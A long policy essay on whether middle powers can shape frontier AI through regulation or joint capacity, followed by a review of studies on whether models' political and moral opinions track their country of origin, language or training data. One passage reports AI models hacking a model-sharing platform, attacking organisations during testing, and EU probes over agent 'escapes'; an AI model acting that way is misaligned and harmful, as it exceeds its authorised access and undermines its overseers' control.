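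Six months earlier, M. V. Iradukunda reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety* (2025), which Schwab and colleagues also summarise. Iradukunda argues that the Code's safety measures all apply to the model rather than to the products built around it. A company following them only in Europe would therefore have to customise the model for each market, which would be so expensive that the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for its signatories.

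Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less than they seem to, since Christoph's exception covers the models Iradukunda writes about. They differ on whether the EU's requirements already affect the model itself or only might one day. In the calculation, Christoph puts S near zero for most of the Act's requirements, while Iradukunda thinks it is large for everything in the Code.

The Code gives each of them some support. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the measures that developers may use to reduce risks to an acceptable level. They include filtering the training data, which is the purest form of early forking, and releasing the model in stages, which a company could do country by country. Campos stresses that the Code sets goals and lets developers choose the mitigations. A company that wants to keep Europe separate can therefore choose the measures that are easiest to apply only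 there, provided they are sufficient to meet the goal.

Some goals require measures that apply beyond Europe. The Code calls on developers to protect model weights from theft, including by their own staff. If a company uses the same weights worldwide, it can't secure them for Europe alone. Biological weapons raise a similar problem, since a filter on European accounts does little to protect Europeans if someone elsewhere uses the unfiltered model to make a pathogen that spreads. A regulator could reasonably refuse to count such a filter as mitigation.

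But even when a company can't limit a measure to one market, the EU may not be the reason it adopted the measure. A company might have guarded its weights without the Code, and Campos says that some of the Code comes close to what developers already do. Neither Christoph's argument nor Iradukunda's can establish what a company would have done without the EU's influence, which we would need to know before crediting the EU with a worldwide change.

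Safety paperwork might also spread, by a different route. In an earlier article, *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), Christoph imagines a compliance team deciding whether to write its safety report for Europe alone or in a form that other regulators can also use. If Canada, Japan and Singapore each required their own report, one shared format could be cheaper than several. He thinks a shared format is most likely in countries that import AI, since those with industrial ambitions may prefer to build up their own evaluators. A shared report would give regulators in those countries better information about the model they already have, without changing the model.

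Christoph thinks EU requirements can shape frontier models only if the EU specifies them early enough. Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (September 2026) found that many of the issues most important to developers were still unclear. A developer can't filter its training data to meet a requirement it learns about after training, and by then a document or a filter for European accounts will usually be the cheaper way to comply.

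## The case that regulation cannot replace capability

The dispute over divisibility is about what a company does once it has to obey a European rule. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who co-wrote *The AI Divide*, doubts that a rule that seriously hurts an American company will last until the company has to obey it. If he is right, middle powers should put their effort elsewhere. Some who agree want them to become very good at using imported AI, and others want them to build more AI together.

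### Why Leicht expects foreign rules to fail

Leicht's January 2026 essay, *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, addresses AI safety advocates, the funders, researchers and campaigners who worry mostly about catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Many of them have pushed for European laws and international treaties in the hope of changing how American companies develop models. Leicht agrees with Bradford that conditions for entering a market can in effect govern how AI is developed, because building a wholly separate product for one market isn't feasible, but he objects to the advocates' approach on political grounds.

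Leicht thinks this kind of law works best the first time. Mid-level officials negotiate it while few politicians or voters are watching, and companies build compliance systems around it, so the law is hard to dislodge by the time a hostile government notices. He suggests that the GDPR succeeded this way. Opposition to each later law arrives sooner, before companies have adjusted. Heads of government now care about AI, and Washington watches closely whenever a foreign authority tries to bind an American technology company. Leicht doesn't expect a Democratic administration to be much more welcoming.

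Leicht therefore predicts that when a European requirement becomes annoying enough, the developer will get around it with the US government's help. Remarks by Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, lend this some support. TechSpot reports that he told CNBC that Europe needs American data centres and AI hardware to take part in the AI economy, and so can't overregulate and fine the companies that supply them. But this is a warning, and confirming Leicht's prediction would take a case in which Brussels gives way.

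Leicht thinks better of the Code of Practice than his conclusion suggests. He calls its safety chapter "a very effective implementation tool" for the part of the AI Act that he thinks has aged best, but he doubts that the transparency it secures goes far enough beyond California's SB 53 to justify the effort. The EU formally requires more, and the Commission has strong powers, but the difference is much smaller if it never uses them against an American company. The comparison also leaves out the Code's possible influence on SB 53. The Code was finished in July 2025, two months before California's legislature passed the bill, and California might have required less without it.

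Leicht also argues that the attempt does harm. In the United States, opponents can dismiss a safety proposal as "European-style", and advocates who announce that they are using foreign law to constrain American companies make treaties harder to reach. In their own countries, the same advocates ask governments to use scarce leverage with Washington for the benefit of the whole world. Some have hesitated to support European computing projects because they fear adding another competitor to the AI race.

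The evidence for the American half of this is thin. Leicht cites no poll and no bill that failed because it looked European, and California and New York have both passed laws on frontier AI. His point about credibility at home is easier to believe, because national and global aims plainly conflict. It also resonated with at least one reader, the Canadian who wrote the forum post *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers* and who had until then seen getting a job at an American organisation as the only way to contribute.

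### Using imported AI well

In *The Race Worth Winning*, a paper for the Foundation for American Innovation, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can still compete, and even lead, in fitting frontier AI into their governments and economies. (Dean Ball has also advised the White House on AI.) To succeed, a country would need contracts and technical arrangements that secure access to foreign models, and public services able to use them. It would also need to hold an economic bottleneck that stays valuable as AI spreads, and to find a way to support its citizens as income moves from wages to capital and from their country to those that build AI.

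In his own essay, Leicht also calls for resilience to misuse. He expects criminals to target rich populations whose governments are slow to prepare, and he wants those governments to speed up defensive technology. American officials who worry about misuse might regulate the models, he writes, but the EU can't, so it would have to pay for defences. This argument assumes that the EU can't regulate the models, which is the point in dispute. But the defences would be worth having anyway, because open-weight models stay in circulation regardless of the law.

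A country that follows this advice largely accepts whatever values imported models have. It could write some terms into its access contracts, but a buyer worried about supply has little leverage to insist on them. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht describes importing as the counterpart to an American export programme, and he has co-written a report on how Washington might run one.

How well importers would do depends partly on who captures the money from AI. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* makes an optimistic case that competition from open-weight models limits what the leading companies can charge and leaves most of the new value with users. In its May 2026 comparison, the most used Chinese model cost $1.15 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25.

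But cheap supply is little use if somebody can switch it off. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) reports that Anthropic had ninety minutes' notice of the June export-control order that led it to suspend two models. The crisis lasted about two weeks, according to Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026).

### Building a frontier model together

That episode prompted Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, to work out what real independence would cost. He argues that a country needs its own frontier model if the best models bring a decisive economic and military advantage and nobody can rely on Washington for access to them. No middle power could afford one alone, so he imagines a coalition spending roughly $500 billion over four years.

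| Item | Cost, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Measures to limit opposition at home, such as electricity subsidies | 80 |
| Staff, including the cost of hiring them away from American companies | 65 |
| Buying up existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
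| Foreign AI agents to write code in the first 18 months | 3 |

Leicht warns that his chip and data-centre figures may be very inaccurate, but he trusts the order of magnitude. He sees the EU, Canada and Australia as the project's likely members. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, given their security ties with the United States. The members' treasuries would carry most of the early risk and own the resulting company, much as European governments once did with Airbus. The project might deploy a frontier model within two years of starting.

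Such a company would give its member countries a power that no regulator has, because their own developer would choose the training data and write the behaviour rules. Senior officials from each country would convey their governments' firm requirements. The company would affect American models only by competing with them.

Leicht rejects the cheaper option of a company that stays a few months behind the leading developers. He argues that if Washington restricts access to the best models, a follower can no longer study and copy them, and if it doesn't, importing them costs less. His argument leaves out the case in which the best models are usually on sale but occasionally become unavailable. The situation in June 2026 most resembles that case, and a slightly weaker model would be a decent backup in it. Leicht concedes that followers slightly reduce American developers' leverage.

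He then writes that "none of this will happen", because he doesn't expect cautious governments to stake $500 billion on a speculative bet. He returns to access deals and adoption, so the essay doesn't really contradict his paper with Ball. In *The Future’s Not Set*, guywj replies that the same coalition could first pool its positions in the chip supply chain and bargain for access. Holding the allies together is the hard part of either plan, but failure would cost less under guywj's.

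### Smaller kinds of joint capacity

In September 2026 Brookings proposed a more modest plan called "modular sovereignty". Middle powers would keep independent capacity at a few important layers of the technology and accept dependence at the others. They would share large training runs, computing power, testing and some datasets, and their companies and universities would build on these shared resources.

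Brookings would start with industrial AI, meaning systems for factories, robots and infrastructure, because American platforms are less dominant there. China is already strong in this area, accounting for 54% of the world's industrial-robot installations in 2024. Brookings therefore favours hospitals, power grids, ports and telecoms, where buyers may refuse Chinese controllers at any price.

The money would come largely from public purchasing. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, works and services a year, while the EU's current tender for large AI computing centres offers up to €10 billion of public funds. Under the plan, governments would promise a fixed share of certain purchases in advance and open their tenders to one another's suppliers. World Trade Organization rules limit how far governments can favour particular countries, though Brookings hopes to use the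 security exceptions. It also admits that the whole effort would need several hundred billion dollars, and that the most likely European and national instruments could supply only tens of billions.

Brookings describes regulation without independent capability as "dependence management". But a purchasing condition is also a rule, and if hospitals in Germany, Japan and South Korea all refuse systems that fail a certain test, suppliers will build systems that pass it. The plan uses the market power that Bradford describes through contracts, which a foreign government may find harder to attack than a fine.

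The partners may not stick together. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, argued in July that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment, according to GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* Colby is not a neutral judge, since his government would rather deal with them one at a time. But Brookings records that France at first opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative. It also describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that would bar Pax Silica members from also joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

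Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, offer a menu of four strategies:

- **Specialise**: become indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has through ASML. A country also has to keep what it builds, and the paper treats Google's purchase of the British company DeepMind in 2014 as a major strategic loss.
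- **Align**: commit to one superpower in return for access, as the United Arab Emirates has with the United States.
- **Share**: pool money, computing power and rules with other countries. The EU is the most developed example.
- **Hedge**: combine several foreign suppliers and build at home only where independence is essential. Japan does this, but it takes a lot of technical skill and may make every supplier suspicious.

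Aligning, sharing and hedging have quite different consequences for standards. Chatham House acknowledges that a country that aligns may have to accept its patron's standards and values even where it dislikes them. Sharing includes harmonised regulation. Hedging depends on technical standards that the buyer writes, because a government can switch suppliers only if it has required their systems to work together. The paper predicts that the EU will never lead at the frontier, but it includes regulatory leadership among the strengths that can raise a middle power's standing.

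### CERRE's middle course

In a CERRE study, Pierre Larouche recommends that the EU keep regulating AI, but with partners and in combination with measures that limit how much power a few companies hold. The EU currently uses the AI Act to control companies directly. It uses competition law and the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law aimed at the largest online platforms, to limit concentration. These two policies have been mostly separate, and Larouche wants to join them and build a "countermodel" to the American and Chinese approaches with the UK, Canada, Japan and Singapore. The partners would regulate moderately and encourage open models and new entrants. He thinks trying to create European giants would probably be futile, partly because no EU institution could direct industry as Washington and Beijing do.

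Amazon and Microsoft supported the study, but tougher competition enforcement would presumably target them, so their interest doesn't explain this recommendation. The recommendation is weaker because of the enforcement record. Larouche notes that no major competition case in the digital sector has yet dealt directly with AI, and that the success of past enforcement is debatable.

His two tools may also conflict. As Larouche observes, a government can watch a few companies more easily than many, and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models assume that few companies make them. If competition policy produced dozens of capable developers, many releasing open weights, no single company could dictate models' values, but the AI Office would find it much harder to check what any of them had done.

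### Replies to the critics

Supporters of regulation can point out that it has worked before. Even Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. Leicht would presumably answthat these changes came when powerful people were paying little attention. The EU's 2001 veto of the merger between General Electric and Honeywell, two famous companies, is a counterexample, but the US government was then less inclined to treat European decisions against American companies as attacks on the country.

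In another essay, *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht himself also counts widespread regulation by countries that AI has left behind as one source of leverage over its progress. A single European law is much weaker than that, so his disagreement with the regulators is partly about scale.

Public attention may also help them. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) suggests that a well-handled crisis could lead to new institutions, although most governments lack the data and tools to prepare for one. Weeks later, in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. That month Fortune described the US government's approach as "essentially a licensing regime" for frontier models. Washington evidently objects to other states controlling AI rather than to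 state control as such, which is much of Leicht's point.

The Commission may soon test his prediction. It plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over these incidents, perhaps in December 2026 or January 2027, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it has confirmed only that it asked both companies for information. An investigation under an existing law is weak evidence of demand for new ones. But it would be highly visible, it could cost American companies a lot of money, and Bloomberg expects it could increase tension with the Trump administration. Leicht expects Europe to back down on enforcement under those conditions.

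García-Herrero and Dutta argue against choosing between rules and capability. They score seven economies on eleven layers of AI production and seven levers of governance, and find that economies strong in one tend to be weak in the other. The EU and India do well on governance and badly on production, and Taiwan does the reverse. The two propose that such economies pool enough computing power to keep essential services running if a foreign supplier withdraws. They argue that this would make dependence reversible, and rules therefore more credible, though they don't claim it would end dependence.

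An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a European safety rule is worth €20 billion to Europe, and losing American models overnight would cost it €100 billion. If Washington credibly threatens to cut access, Europe should drop the rule. Now suppose hospitals and tax offices can move within days to open-weight models on shared computers, which reduces the loss to €15 billion. Europe can then keep the rule and accept the disruption.

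The argument depends on that second figure. If leading models are as decisive as Leicht fears, a modest fallback would still leave Europe with most of the €100 billion loss, and only his $500 billion project would help. A modest fallback would prevent much of that loss if models a few months old can do most of what leading models can do.

Capability could also give middle powers influence over the models themselves. Leicht allows that middle powers in a position of strength "might once again affect AI development". The research organisation Forethought has published a plan in which middle powers would preserve as much economic and military leverage as they can, then use it to ensure that superintelligent systems refuse to help the United States or China disempower them. Middle powers would then have bargained for a normative standard in models built abroad.

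Each of these positions would be hard to maintain against certain evidence:

| Position | Who argues for it | Evidence that should change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China will control frontier AI | Winter-Levy and Leicht | A developer changes a frontier model worldwide because of another country's rule |
| Access to the European market shapes models everywhere | Bradford, for EU rules in general; Iradukunda, for the Code | Developers keep selling in Europe but confine their changes to European documents and filters |
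| Companies can limit most AI Act compliance to Europe | Christoph | Developers repeatedly retrain models for Europe and sell the same versions elsewhere |
| Middle powers should adopt AI well and stop trying to regulate its development | Leicht; Leicht and Ball make the case for adoption | The EU imposes a costly change on an American developer and keeps it in force despite pressure from Washington |
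| Middle powers need joint capacity | Brookings; Leicht, if access to the best models becomes unreliable | Imported models stay reliably available for years, and countries without their own lose little |
| The EU and its partners should combine regulation with competition policy | CERRE | Enforcement leaves the same few companies in control, or the partners prefer separate deals with Washington |
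| Rules need a modest shared fallback | García-Herrero and Dutta | Governments with a working fallback still drop their rules when a supplier threatens to leave |

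## Do a model's values follow the country that built it?

Researchers have put the same questions to models from several countries, and the answers differ by country much more on some topics than on others. Chinese models repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan or Xinjiang much more often than American models do. But it is hard to guess where a model's developer is based from its answer on whether divorce is justifiable or whether Switzerland needs a national minimum wage. People who expect Americans and Chinese to choose the values in AI usually assume that building a model fixes its values, which these results support only in part.

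These experiments measure the opinions a model expresses when asked, which the word "values" describes only loosely. The same model may express different opinions in another language.

### Questions on which Beijing has a position

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the evaluation company Vals AI, tested recent models from six countries on hundreds of sensitive questions about China in English, Russian, Spanish, and simplified and traditional Chinese. An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, presented the government favourably by Western liberal-democratic standards, or sided with state authority.

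The six most pro-China models among the 25 in the main ranking were all Chinese. Below them, a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its rank. South Korea's Solar Pro 4 came seventh, ahead of four Chinese models, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked as more pro-China than the Chinese model MiMo V2.6 Pro. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.3 Flash, answered a question about whether China violates human rights with a plain yes. Apart from DeepSeek's latest model, recent Chinese models rarely refused to answer. More often they endorsed the official position within an ordinary answer, which a user is less likely to notice.

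Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech report, describes a harsher result from Aleph Alpha, the German firm that agreed to merge with Cohere. Aleph Alpha chose 967 questions on subjects sensitive in China. Its automated grader rated only 17% to 41% of the answers from six Chinese models as balanced, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for Mistral Small. The Chinese models' answers to general questions unrelated to China were mostly balanced. One exception was Qwen 3.6, which ended an answer about censorship in the United States by defending China's internet governance. Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies, so it profits from such findings.

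The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, measures what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points a model agrees with. In November 2025 it found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored about the same in Chinese. In an earlier evaluation, NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it published results on capability and cost but none on censorship.

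A US agency is hardly a neutral judge of Chinese models, but academic research has found similar results. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, a hundred times each, in 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, while the five American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

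### Morals and domestic policy

Early work on moral and cultural values mostly tested American models. In 2024 Tao and colleagues asked five of OpenAI's GPT models ten questions from international values surveys. They placed the answers on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which arranges countries along two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. The models' positions were close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. This could mean that American models have American values, but the study included no Chinese models for comparison.

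Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models, including four Chinese ones. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten all fell in its self-expression half, whatever their origin. By the paper's coordinates, the Chinese model Yi-6B is about half a unit from GPT-4o, closer than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is about 2.4 units away.

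Nguyen and Ahmad warn against reading much into such distances. For each model and question they calculated a ratio of noise to signal:

(spread across repeated runs + spread across rewordings) ÷ spread between models

If a model's answers on a ten-point scale vary by 0.3 points when the researcher repeats a question and by 1.2 when the wording changes, the noise totals 1.5 points. If different models typically differ by 1 point, the ratio of noise to difference is 1.5, so the noise is larger than the difference between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases. Changing the tone of the instructions moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, about as far as GPT-4o is from Claude. Most of the models were small or old, and newer ones may be more consistent, but GPT-4o failed this test on six of the ten questions.

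A larger comparison avoids some of this by averaging many runs. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two questionnaires to ten American and ten Chinese models, 20 times in each condition. One was a 36-item test of moral priorities, such as care, loyalty and purity. The other was 19 items from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia or corporal punishment are justifiable. They then compared the models' answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American respondents, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of answers have the same pattern of priorities, 0 when the patterns are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

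All 20 models resembled Americans more than Chinese people. On the World Values Survey items, their similarity to Chinese respondents was on average about 0.30 lower than their similarity to American respondents. The regression implies that this gap was about a tenth smaller for Chinese models (roughly 0.285) than for American ones (roughly 0.315). Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, also narrowed the gap only slightly. On average, the Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did.

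The moral questionnaire is weaker evidence because it barely distinguishes Chinese people from Americans. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. The survey items do distinguish the two groups, and the models' answers to them are again closer to the Americans'.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, got a similar result with a third survey. They tested eight models, including two from DeepSeek and one from Mistral, and most were closest to American culture by default. Seven moved towards another country's culture when told to, though the models had trouble doing this for China and Japan.

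Haslett and colleagues can only guess at the cause, since developers keep their training data secret. About half the text on the web is in English. Chinese developers may also have trained on the output of American models, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek. And most companies train their models to be "harmless", which fits American respondents' high ratings for care better than Chinese respondents' average ratings.

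Political opinions could still differ by country even though moral ones don't. In 2024, Buyl and colleagues argued that models reflect the ideology of their creators, with Chinese models favouring centralised government and Western models favouring liberal democracy. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested that claim on Swiss politics, where the Chinese government has no official position to enforce. The study gave a Swiss election questionnaire to 66 models from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. The models clustered left of the parliament's centre, and country of origin had no detectable effect (p = 0.87). The leading models from different families agreed with one another more than politicians in the same party did.

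Barmettler's second experiment is a reason not to rely too heavily on questionnaires. Given the official booklets for 48 real referendums, the leading models mostly sided with centrist parties, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. The exceptions to the centrist pattern were Mistral's model, from Paris, and Grok, from the United States. Despite their different origins, both voted no on most proposals, progressive and conservative alike (83% for Mistral's model and 94% for Grok), so any political leaning they share is against change.

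### What Chinese law demands and what officials check

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. As Pan and Xu explain, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. It must also ensure that its training data is lawful, and prevent illegal output by screening and retraining. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing.

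The Cyberspace Administration of China audits models, focusing heavily on how they respond to politically sensitive questions. After a further campaign from April to July 2025, the agency reported that the developer BaiChuan had dropped questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters.

Pan and Xu tried to separate the effect of these rules from other explanations. Switching to English reduced refusals, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between languages, which suggests that Chinese training text wasn't the main cause. The difference between Chinese and American models was also much smaller on the 30 less sensitive topics in the set, where weaker technology or different customers should have hurt the Chinese models too. The version of ChatGLM that they tested came out before the Measures took effect and refused far less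 than later Chinese models, though this comparison rests on a single model. Pan and Xu stress that their study can't prove causation, but regulation explains the pattern better than the other explanations do.

It also helps explain why a model would avoid discussing Tiananmen Square but raise no objection to divorce. "Core socialist values" could in principle cover family life and sexual morality, but the auditors concentrate on politically sensitive questions, and a company has little reason to retrain a model on a subject that nobody checks. Chinese officials may also be content with the models' answers on divorce, although Chinese survey respondents are less approving of it than those answers are.

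### The language of the question

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) measured tone rather than refusals. The study had two American and two Chinese models write letters, plots, reports and similar texts about 60 political issues, half concerning the United States and half China. Each model received 36,000 prompts, which combined every issue with 100 templates, three framings and two languages. The table gives the share of texts on Chinese issues that were entirely favourable.

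| Model | Country | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.0% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.3 | United States | 7.0% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Qwen-3 | China | 6.3% | 29.5% |

An American model answering in Chinese was twice as likely to write a wholly favourable text as DeepSeek answering in English. Across all 60 issues, changing the language shifted the distribution of stances slightly more than changing the country of origin did (0.066 against 0.056, on a measure that is zero when two distributions match). But Chinese models also wrote more favourably about Tibet and the treatment of Uyghurs, and American models about American foreign policy. The results therefore support Buyl and colleagues' thesis fairly well on geopolitics and poorly on Swiss domestic policy.

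Pan and Xu found that a model's country of origin matters more than language, while Lim and Röttger found the reverse. Both results can hold if developers add the refusals on purpose and much of the tone comes from the training text.

In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced that second route in six linked studies. They first searched a large open training dataset for wording from Chinese state-coordinated media and found it in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, 1.64% of the total. The share was as high as 24% among documents mentioning certain political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove the material just by blocking those sites. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic could complete 3% to 10% of distinctive state-media phrases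 from memory.

Waight and colleagues then trained Meta's Llama 2, whose original training data included little Chinese text, on state-scripted news articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers about China were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. After 64,000, it answered that China was not an autocracy. Finally, they asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. An audit of 37 other countries also found that the less free a country's press was, the more favourable the answers about its government tended to be in its own language.

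The team has repeated some of these tests on newer models. On the project's *Model Audit* page, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores only 59%. The test compares each model's Chinese answers with its own English ones, so this score doesn't mean DeepSeek is more critical of Beijing than GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 24% of the prompts in at least one language, slightly more than DeepSeek did.

The Chinese government therefore influences American models without regulating them, and Waight and colleagues think this is probably unintentional. Other institutions could do the same. The researchers expect the influence to be strongest where an institution publishes a lot of consistently worded text in a language that is scarce in training data and that few people speak outside the institution's country. Estonia's health ministry might fit that description better than the US government does. A small exercise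 on vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries suggested that public health agencies already have this kind of influence.

Language may also be a clue about the user. Ozerov found that some models were more favourable to China when told they worked for a company in mainland China than for one in the United States. A customer can change this with one line of instructions, so some of what looks like national character is an adjustment to the likely audience.

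### American companies and their government

A test of ten AI models, most of them American, suggests that a model's country of origin doesn't by itself determine its values. Osmonbekov (2026) describes the test in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, an article in Fortune. Researchers from Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, worked from Australia and asked the models to produce political criticism such as protest flyers. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about five freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a flyer against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand, but fulfilled every request for one against Donald Trump or King Charles.

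Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests. Gemini 3 Pro refused many, and in the Thai and Cambodian cases it nearly always cited criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch in its reasoning. Google's two models thus behaved quite differently, and Gemini 3 Pro applied Thai law to a user in Australia. No one has shown that Thailand asked Google for this. It is a rare case of a middle power's norms appearing in an American frontier developer's model, though not the kind that most advocates of middle-power influence want.

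The US government also has a rule about political content. Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and lists diversity, equity and inclusion among the dogmas to be kept out. The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance to agencies that December. The order covers only federal purchases and doesn't restrict what companies sell to other customers, whereas Chinese companies need approval to offer a public service at all. Barmettler's data, collected between January 2025 and March 2026, show no rightward shift. Among twelve pairs of older and newer models, the newer model was further left in six and further right in six. The comparison wasn't designed to test the order, but a large effect would probably have been visible.

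The US government has fought harder over what models may do for it. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's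 speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

This dispute concerns conditions of use, which a company can change without retraining its model. But it shows that "American values" is too vague a label for Claude's values. The developer and the Defense Department disagreed about a normative standard, and the government punished the company instead of dictating the answer. China's regulators, by contrast, can withhold approval of a service until its developer complies.

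### Removing what the developer put in

Some of DeepSeek's censorship happens only in its hosted service. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the online interface returning the error message "Content Exists Risk" in place of an answer. Someone who runs the model on their own computer avoids that filter. Open weights would weaken Beijing's influence abroad if all the censorship worked this way.

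But much of the censorship is in the weights. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that Alibaba's freely downloadable Qwen doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of Hong Kong's 2019 protests. *R1dacted* (2025) took 10,030 prompts that tend to trigger censorship in DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and tested them on V3, the general model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only 13%. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose the prompts for their effect on R1, but it suggests that DeepSeek added much of the censorship in later training. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that it had skipped this step in 96% of the refusals in one test set.

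Other people can try to train away what a developer adds in later training. Willison (2024) described tests in which modified versions of Qwen 2 seemed to have lost most of the original's censorship. Ozerov found that some newer Qwen derivatives lean less towards China than the original, but that the original's lean can still resurface.

Evidence conflicts on whether censorship passes from one model to another through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the San Francisco company CTGT distilled a model from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model answered that, according to the evidence, the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type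 facilities". However, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which R1's censorship passed to models distilled from it. Jarvis AI reports that Aleph Alpha found the party line in 17% of answers from Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2, an American model. Aleph Alpha attributes this to about 3,500 of the 9.3 million training examples, which DeepSeek and Qwen had generated.

The material used for distillation may explain the difference. CTGT was distilling for financial reasoning, so its training data may have included few political answers for the model to copy. If Aleph Alpha is right about Nvidia's model, a tiny share of examples can be enough when they directly address the sensitive subjects. But CTGT tested only one pair of models, and Aleph Alpha has offered an interpretation of the cause without an experiment that isolates it.

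A buyer can test a model on subjects it already knows to check, such as Tiananmen Square, but testing for unknown ones is harder. In November 2026 a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another congressional committee warned that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The same is true of American models, as Nvidia's apparent case shows.

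### Models built elsewhere

Countries that pay for a national model often hope it will reflect their values, but there is little sign of this so far. In Ozerov's ranking, the models from outside the United States and China are scattered: Korea's Solar Pro 4 is seventh from the pro-China end, Mistral Large 4 fifteenth, Canada's Command A Plus seventeenth and Germany's Kolibri-1 twentieth. The French and Canadian models in Barmettler's sample don't stand apart from the American and Chinese ones on Swiss policy. Mistral Small did give the most balanced answers about China in the figures from Aleph Alpha's test, but that is weak evidence of a European outlook.

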